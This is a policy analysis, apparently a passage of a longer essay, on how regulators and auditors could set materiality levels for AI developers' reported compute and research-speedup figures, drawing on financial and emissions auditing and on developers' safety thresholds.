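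Months of progress also suit some decisions better than others. A regulator deciding how many staff it needs to review new models needs to know how much progress each year will bring. A regulator preparing for a particular dangerous capability needs to know when it will arrive. Suppose that capability is 24 months away at the pace without AI. If the reported speedup is 1.20 but the true one is 1.26, the capability arrives in 19 months instead of 20, and the regulator has about a month less warning than it expected. With speedups of 10 and 10.5, the two dates are less than four days apart. As the speedup grows, the same 5 percent error becomes more serious for the regulator planning its staff and, in days, less serious for the one preparing for the capability.

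None of the three benchmarks works for every purpose, so the regulator has to start from how it will use the figure. AI developers have already tied some of their own decisions to the pace of research.

### Danger levels defined by the pace of research

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve AI companies. Six of the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, list the automation of AI research among the dangers they cover.

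The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets the threshold at "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The company compares its pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

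OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post criticising the framework, says one way to reach that level is for improvement from one model generation to the next to run five times as fast for several months. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, also covers machine learning research, but it describes the acceleration only as substantial compared with historical rates. Without a number for that threshold, nobody can say how large a reporting error would have to be to hide that it had been crossed.

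For the other two companies, the distance to the threshold can serve as the materiality level, as it could for training compute.

| Reported pace | Error that would reach 2 | Error that would reach 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 67% | 317% |
| 1.7 | 18% | 194% |
| 1.97 | 1.5% | 154% |
| 4.5 | already above | 11% |

The third row shows the figure METR calculated from Anthropic's private risk report. An error of 1.5 percent would have been decisive, although the experts could hardly settle the question. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

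Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers the model. If the company also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model.

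These thresholds are voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A threshold could therefore become legally binding if a company includes it in that framework. Anthropic addresses such laws in separate compliance frameworks, so a mistake about the threshold in its own policy would not automatically break the law.

### Why the distance is hard to measure

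Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the total pace, so a regulator that compared it with a research speedup would be comparing two different quantities. A company whose pace has doubled would probably have met the threshold, even though its research speedup may be only 1.7. Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in April because readers could take "doubling" to mean researchers' productivity.

The size of an error also depends on the unit. In the policy's example, a year of ordinary progress combines three times as much compute with algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Twice that rate means two such years of progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain. A developer that doubled the ninefold gain and reported 18-fold as "twice the progress" would have a pace of only 1.3 times the ordinary rate. A pace of 1.9, just below the threshold of 2, gives a 65-fold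 gain. That is 5 percent short of the threshold as a pace but 20 percent short as a gain, so under a materiality level of 10 percent, the difference would be material only if measured as a gain.

The critic of OpenAI's threshold objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how long "several months" is. At five times the old pace, seven months of research produce 35 months of progress, close to the roughly three years that the critic warns could accumulate before the threshold takes effect. Each month of disagreement about the duration therefore changes the total by five months of progress at the old pace. Without these definitions, an auditor could check the speed to within 1 percent and still not know whether OpenAI had reached the threshold.

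Anthropic can also meet its threshold on the basis of expected progress. Zinner reports that the company stated in an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A reported speedup of 1.9 could therefore be exactly right even if the threshold had already been met. The company did not name the future models or give the acceleration it expects from them, and its forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish. A checker would need to see those forecasts as well as the measured pace.

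One good reason to count expectations is that a measured speedup goes out of date quickly. If Anthropic's speedup rose by 40 percent in six months, as one version of the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes, it grew by about 6 percent a month. At that rate, even a perfectly measured figure could be 6 percent too low on the day of publication, because Anthropic's risk reports can describe the situation up to 30 days earlier. The gap would keep growing until the next report, three to six months later. A regulator that insisted on 5 percent accuracy would gain little unless it also asked for more frequent reports.

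### Measuring an error from the edge of a range

International Standard on Auditing 540 treats accounting estimates, which are figures that nobody can measure exactly, much as the American standard does. The auditor can work out the range that the evidence supports. If the reported figure falls outside that range, the misstatement is the difference between the figure and the nearest point of the range.

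Suppose a developer reports a speedup of 2.0 and the evidence supports anything from 1.3 to 1.8. The misstatement is at least 0.2. The checker may think 1.55 is the most likely figure, but cannot count the full difference of 0.45 as misstatement because the evidence does not rule out 1.8. An error of 0.2 is 10 percent of the reported multiplier, 20 percent of the reported excess over 1, or 2.4 months of progress a year. It would be material if the threshold were 5 percent of the multiplier, but not if it were three months of progress a year.

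If a duty begins at a speedup of 2, the error is material however the regulator measures it, because the reported speedup is at the threshold and every figure the evidence supports is below it. A safety regulator might not mind much, since the overstatement subjects the developer to extra duties.

The method is less suitable when a developer understates its speedup. If it reports 1.2 on the same evidence, the nearest point of the range is 1.3, so the misstatement is only 0.1, even though the true speedup could be 1.8. At 1.8, the developer would make 7.2 more months of progress a year than the regulator expects. Measuring from the nearest point makes sense in company accounts, because managers are responsible for making estimates and the auditor should not replace one reasonable judgement with another. But when a developer understates its research speedup, other people bear much of the risk.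 A regulator could measure understatements from the far end of the range, as emissions authorities do when they assume the higher figure for a factory with incomplete records. The error would then be 0.6, and the developer would have a reason to collect better evidence.

### When the range is much wider than the level

The range in the example was 0.5 wide, but METR's range for Anthropic's pace was 1.8 wide, from 1.1 to 2.9. It came from varying the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. A checker would normally narrow such a range by rejecting the weaker analyses, but Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic could have reported any figure in the range without a misstatement. The width of the range is about 19 times a 5 percent materiality level for a reported figure of 1.9.

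Financial auditors have met this problem too. *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates* (Christensen, Glover and Wood, 2012) gave examples of public companies' estimates whose uncertainty was many times the materiality level. The companies had calculated most of these values from their own models and assumptions. The paper concluded that auditors might no longer be able to provide the assurance that the standards required for such figures. Christensen, Glover and Wood chose their examples to show that the problem exists, so the paper is not evidence of how common it is.

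The standard has since moved in their direction. Guidance in the older version of ISA 540 suggested that auditors would ordinarily narrow the range to no more than performance materiality. The 2018 version allows for a range several times materiality, and the company's disclosure of the uncertainty then becomes more important.

This compromise works better for a bank than it would for an AI developer. A bank's accounts may contain one very uncertain figure among many that the auditor can check, such as cash and customer deposits, while a report on research speedup may contain only the uncertain figure.

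Materiality would still be useful for errors within a stated method. Suppose a developer promises to compare benchmark scores for all its models, including internal ones, before and after October 2025. It reports 1.7 but accidentally leaves out its newest internal models, and including them gives 1.9. A checker who repeats the calculation can report a 12 percent misstatement, even if nobody knows whether 1.9 is close to the true speedup.

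### Reporting a range

The most direct remedy for false precision is to require a range instead of a single figure. Anthropic's August report shows what readers can miss without one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version, said this was more likely too high than too low, and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public version gave only the upper limit of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

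A developer can protect itself by reporting a very wide range. A report of "between 1 and 5" will almost never be wrong, but it is too vague to help most readers. The regulator would therefore have to specify how confident the developer must be that the true figure lies within the range, and which sources of uncertainty the range must include. METR's confidence interval, for example, left out uncertainty from the choice of models.

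Fixed bands, such as 1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 2, and 2 to 5, would prevent developers from choosing their own band widths. An error would be material if it put the developer in the wrong band. But a developer with an estimate of 1.97 would have to choose between two bands on almost no evidence. The developer could instead give a probability for each band, such as a 45 percent chance that the speedup is above 2. A regulator could compare these probabilities with later evidence, but with two to four reports a year, it would take a long time to find out whether a developer was well calibrated.

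Anthropic's policy contains something close to a qualitative materiality test for what a report leaves out. A risk report counts as "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions. Under the policy, Anthropic also asks outside reviewers whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the company. The test resembles the Supreme Court's reasonable shareholder standard and involves no percentage. A regulator could apply it to reported ranges by treating the omission of an analysis as material if including it would widen the range past a threshold.

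### Checking the method and its inputs

A checker can often tell that a method is poor without knowing the right answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Most of Anthropic's tests of model autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR did not need its own estimate of the research speedup to judge that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

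The EU's emissions rules similarly set the required accuracy of fuel meters in advance. An AI regulator could approve a benchmark index, a minimum number of survey respondents and a rule about which models to include. The checker would then confirm that the developer had followed these requirements and copied the data correctly.

But no method of measuring research speedup has a known margin of error, as a calibrated meter does. A developer could follow an approved method perfectly and still publish a figure that was far too low, for instance if staff held back tasks, as they did in METR's second trial. Approved methods would also become outdated, since new models would soon make the benchmarks too easy. The regulator could ask for results from two different methods, which would at least reveal a large disagreement.

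### Applying materiality only to things a company can count

A 5 percent threshold has a clear meaning for headcount or for the share of a company's compute used for research. If a developer reports 1,000 researchers and has 1,080, a checker can find the other 80 on the payroll. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for several such metrics, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would reduce the need for redactions.

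Readers may trust a number that measures the wrong thing because somebody has checked it. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. A checker could confirm that the increase in code was 8.0 and not 8.4, but readers would still not know the research speedup.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, and suggest reading several together. For example, a company that uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work may have a serious problem, whatever its speedup. This is a strong argument for collecting such counts as warnings, but a regulator cannot use them to decide whether the pace of research has doubled.

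The critic of OpenAI's threshold would replace the speedup with a test result. Development would stop when an independent body found that models could complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, with a 50% success rate. Outsiders could run this test without seeing the company's records. But it would measure what a model can do rather than how fast research is going, and a company with a capable model might not have enough compute to benefit much from it.

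### Limited assurance, or none

A checker who cannot promise that a reported speedup is free of material misstatement could instead give limited assurance, stating only that they found nothing to suggest one. This would describe a short review honestly and let outside checks begin before the methods have matured. It would particularly suit the inputs to the speedup estimate, such as survey responses and training records.

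Limited assurance is a poor label for an uncertain result, though, because it normally means that the checker did less work. More work would not necessarily have narrowed METR's range, but the label might lead a reader to conclude that a longer review would have settled the matter. In its eleven weeks, METR's team reviewed internal performance data and, according to Lorica, interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

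A checked figure of 1.7 looks more reliable than an unchecked one, but if the check could detect only arithmetic errors, readers would be wrong to trust it more. Refusing all assurance would avoid that misunderstanding. Developers might also do better to describe the trend in words, as Anthropic did when it wrote that Claude Fable 5.1's ability to accelerate internal research was "in line with current trends".

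Such wording is hard to get wrong, so it is nearly useless to a regulator. If the trend is itself an acceleration, a model can be in line with it and still bring the company past a threshold. Without an outside check, nobody would have learned that "less than a factor of 2" meant 1.97.

### An illustrative rule

A regulator could combine several of these options. The developer would state its method in advance and report a range with a central estimate. A checker would repeat the calculation, and an error would be material if it moved the central estimate by more than 5 percent or moved either end of the range across a published threshold. Omitting a reasonable analysis that would have either effect would also be material. Headcount and other counts would have their own materiality levels. If the range included a published threshold, the regulator would treat the developer as having crossed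 it until better evidence narrowed the range.

The 5 percent in this rule is meant to catch mistakes in the calculation, and the regulator could choose 3 or 8 percent without much effect. The treatment of ranges that include a threshold matters far more, and it would place a heavy burden on developers. If ranges were as wide as 1.1 to 2.9, almost any company whose research had sped up noticeably would have to accept the duties that begin at 2. Developers could fairly complain that they had extra duties because the measurements were immature. The regulator could reduce the burden by attaching modest duties, such as more frequent reports, to the bottom of the range and reserving a pause in development for cases where most of the range lies above the threshold.

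Under this rule, Anthropic's August statement would have been materially misleading. With only a percentage test, it would have passed, because 1.97 is less than 2.

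## Who should set the materiality level, and how can its misuse be prevented?

Regulations set the materiality level for emissions verifiers, while financial auditors choose it themselves. Whoever sets the level for AI figures will determine how much checking developers have to pay for and which mistakes count against them, so developers have a reason to try to influence the choice.

### What proposals for auditing AI developers say

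*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, describes four assurance levels. The table shows what each level could establish about a developer's compute, along with the paper's own rough cost estimates.

| Level | Length of audit | Cost | What the auditor could say about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | little, because the auditor mostly trusts the company's figures |
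| 2, moderate | months | $1 million or more | the records examined are sound, but there may be undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | several years | several million dollars a year | there are no undisclosed major training runs |
| 4, very high | continuous | several million dollars a year | there are no hidden runs, even fairly small ones |

The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes level 3 as very difficult at the time and level 4 as infeasible.

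The paper does not appear to give a materiality level for any of the four. In its example of a level 3 conclusion, the auditor confirms that no undisclosed training run exceeded "the agreed threshold", but someone would still have to set that threshold. The paper also says that, unlike in finance, there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new audit. Finance is less settled than this comparison suggests, because the levels in audit firms' manuals vary so much.

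The paper attaches a percentage to the word "material" only when discussing the auditor's income. In other fields, it is often considered a threat to independence when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees. The paper suggests that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are few leading developers.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss auditors who work for the company and report to its board. They also appear to give no number for materiality, probably because they focus mainly on whether safety controls work. They do say that internal auditors can give only limited assurance if they cannot see enough evidence, such as system logs. Internal auditors could catch many errors before a report reaches the regulator, but they would be a poor choice to set the materiality level because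 outsiders may see their work as the company checking itself.

### Regulator or auditor?

A materiality level fixed by law would treat developers alike, as long as the law also specified which computation to count. Suppose instead that auditors set their own levels, and two developers each report 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and leave out another 12 percent. If one auditor uses a level of 10 percent and the other uses 15 percent, only the report audited at 10 percent fails, although both models are over the EU's compute threshold.

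The law is slower to change, however. The European Commission amended its verification regulation only twice between 2018 and the start of 2025, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. An auditor can revise the materiality level during an audit. This flexibility matters little for compute if the level depends on the distance to a legal threshold, because the level then changes whenever the threshold does. It matters more for research speedup, where a benchmark can become too easy within months. But *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that while rigid standards can reduce an audit to ticking boxes, loose ones let companies shop around for a convenient opinion.

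The regulator is also better placed than the auditor to say how large an error would matter, because it knows what it will do with the figure. The auditor knows how hard such an error is to find, so it should choose the performance materiality and the samples.

Both may struggle to find qualified staff. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred people working on safety evaluations of frontier AI. Under the EU's carbon border rules, verifiers are accredited separately for each group of goods, so that they have to understand the factories they check. An AI regulator could also accredit checkers separately for compute and research speedup, because reading chip logs and judging a staff survey take different skills.

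Regulators and auditors can involve others in setting the materiality level. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that several groups should help set thresholds. The survey concerned thresholds for extra safety measures, not for reporting errors, but the case for consulting widely is similar.

The best reason to put the level in law is that the developer will usually pay the auditor. A higher level means less work for the auditor and fewer corrections for the developer, so neither has much reason to object to it. The fees can be large. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting.

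But setting a limit in law does not ensure that auditors report honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law limited factories' pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors who measured it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the limit when the true readings were typically higher. The researchers then assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far fewer polluting factories as compliant. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the study as rare evidence on how to pay auditors.

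An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, although a randomly assigned checker would need time to learn the developer's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* also lists payment by insurers and a levy on the industry, but does not yet recommend any one option. Relying on donations does not entirely avoid the problem. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Brundage's institute, AVERI, has received money from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability.

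If developers keep paying their verifiers, the European Commission's verification regulation offers a partial remedy. It requires contracts to let verifiers charge for extra time when they find errors, so they do not lose money by investigating them.

### A legal maximum with a review date

A law could also set a maximum level and let the checker choose a lower one. The EU's emissions rules come close to this, because a verifier must treat any error above the legal percentage as material and may treat a smaller one as material too. Suppose the maximum for a developer's reported safety research compute is 10 percent. If the developer's logs had gaps last year, the checker could use 6 percent and take larger samples.

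A checker who depends on the developer for future work may never use this power. In 2013, the FRC found that British auditors often defaulted to the highest performance materiality their manuals allowed. A regulator could require checkers to explain in writing why they used the maximum, though many would probably copy the same paragraph from report to report. Letting the regulator order a lower level itself would help more, but it would then need staff who know the developer well enough to do so.

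The first maximum will be partly a guess, especially for research speedup, so the law should set a review date, which the EU's rules for imports lack. A review after 12 months would follow about three major model releases, at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite. By then, the regulator could see how many errors checkers had found and whether any would have changed a decision. It could also have two checkers examine the same evidence, a test of audit quality that *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests. If they often disagreed about which errors were material, the rule would need clearer wording.

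Frequent changes to the level would make it harder to compare one year's reports with the next, since an error that passed in 2027 might fail in 2028. Checkers could reduce this problem by telling the regulator the size of every uncorrected error, so that the regulator could apply either year's level. If the regulator missed the review date, the old level should stay in force, because otherwise checkers would have no level to use.

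### How developers could exploit a known level

A developer that knows the materiality level can keep its errors just below it. Suppose a developer has promised to spend 3 percent of its compute on safety research, and the materiality level for that figure is 10 percent. It spends 2.75 percent and reports 3 percent. The error is about 8 percent of the reported figure, so a checker who planned to find errors of 10 percent may miss it.

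If the checker finds the error, the regulator can borrow the emissions rule that operators must correct every known misstatement, though developers would then spend time correcting some errors that affect nobody's decisions. The regulator can also ban deliberate misstatements of any size, as American law does for company books, but enforcing that ban requires proof of what somebody knew.

Neither rule helps with errors that nobody finds, and a developer has little reason to look for mistakes in its own favour. A regulator could look for an unusual number of reports just below a threshold, the pattern that exposed the auditors in Gujarat. But the regulator would be comparing perhaps 20 AI developers instead of hundreds of factories, and three reports just under a threshold could easily be a coincidence.

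Many small errors in the same direction are harder to catch. Suppose a developer trains a model in four equally large stages and can measure the compute for each to within 4 percent, 19 times out of 20. Honest errors would partly cancel out, so the total would be accurate to within about 2 percent just as often. If the developer instead chooses the lowest reasonable figure for every stage, the total will be 4 percent too low. Auditors would still find no misstatements to add up, because each figure is within the range they accept.

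The checker can respond by looking at the direction of the developer's choices as well as their size. Four low choices out of four would happen by chance one time in 16, so that would be weak evidence of bias. Ten out of ten would happen about one time in a thousand. The checker could therefore keep a tally over several years. Tracking direction takes more work, because the checker has to make a best estimate for every item instead of only confirming that the developer's figure is reasonable.

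A developer can also enlarge the benchmark. Suppose it uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for research and training, and the materiality level is 5 percent of "total compute", or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is material. If the developer decides that total compute includes running its models for customers, the total might rise to 10²⁷ FLOP and the materiality level to 5 × 10²⁵, so the same error would no longer be material. Financial auditors similarly enlarge their benchmark when they add costs back to profit before taking 5 percent of it.

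For compute, the regulator can prevent this by defining the benchmark itself. This is harder for research speedup because experts still disagree about how to measure it. A developer could instead commit to its definitions before the reporting period begins, including the earlier period it will compare progress with. Scientists call this pre-registration, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it for audit tests. But a method chosen in January may be outdated by June. The regulator could allow a change if the developer reported results under both methods for a year, though this would mean doing the calculation twice.

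### Should the level be public?

Keeping the materiality level secret would make it harder for companies to stay just below it. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should hide their test questions from AI companies for a similar reason, since a company that knew the questions could train its models to answer them. But auditors could disclose the level without revealing what they will check, just as students can know an exam's pass mark without knowing its questions.

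The level would also be hard to keep secret. Developers would learn roughly what it was from which errors checkers accepted, and large developers would learn fastest because they have more reports checked. Readers would not know what a checker's approval meant. A developer that failed could reasonably complain that nobody had told it how accurate its report had to be.

It is therefore better to publish the legal maximum and keep the checker's working methods confidential, including the samples and the performance materiality. If the checker chooses a stricter level for one developer, it could disclose that level after finishing the work. The developer would not know in advance exactly how precise its records had to be, but could avoid most of the risk by correcting every error it found.

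Publishing the exact level used for a particular model can unintentionally reveal how much compute the developer reported. Suppose the level is the distance to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, as a percentage of the reported compute. If a checker announces that the level was 11.1 percent, anyone can calculate that the developer reported about 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer considers its compute a trade secret, the regulator can publish the formula and keep the result confidential.

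### Should understatements face a stricter level?

A developer may gain from understating its compute to a regulator and from overstating its research speedup to investors. A safety regulator has more reason to worry about understatements of either figure, because they can hide risks and the developer's obligations. A developer that overstates its compute mostly harms itself and will usually want to correct the mistake.

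These are good reasons to be stricter about understatements. A regulator might, for example, tolerate overstatements of up to 10 percent but understatements of only 2 percent.

But developers would respond by overstating their compute. A developer that could measure its compute only to within 5 percent would add a few percent to be safe. If it added 5 percent in the first year of the rule, fourfold growth would look like 4.2-fold growth. Other developers would add different amounts, so their figures would no longer be comparable. A developer could also remove the padding later to make its growth look slower than it was.

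For research speedup, the padding would mislead investors as well, and could lead them to pay too much for the shares.

The regulator can avoid this by asking for the developer's best estimate, applying the same materiality level to overstatements and understatements, and being cautious in its own decision. Suppose it considers wrongly exempting a model ten times as bad as wrongly imposing duties on one. It should then treat a model as over the threshold whenever the probability that it is over exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Likewise, if a developer reports the whole range for an uncertain research speedup, the regulator can act on the top of that range without making the developer publish a figure it does not believe. The regulator would have to defend its caution openly, and it would still impose duties on some developers who should not have them.

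Checkers can also search harder for understatements without biasing the record. To find a training run that the developer left out, the checker should start from a separate record, such as the list of jobs that ran on the developer's chips, and see whether each job appears in the report. This works better than checking the report's own entries, but it takes longer, and at the lower assurance levels the checker may not have access to the full list.

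A developer might still report a low speedup to the regulator and a high one to investors. The regulator could require the developer to explain any difference, which may be innocent, for example if one figure covers only coding and the other covers overall progress. The regulator could easily compare the figures for a listed company, whose statements to investors are mostly public. For a private company, it would have to ask for confidential investor presentations, which developers would probably resist sharing.
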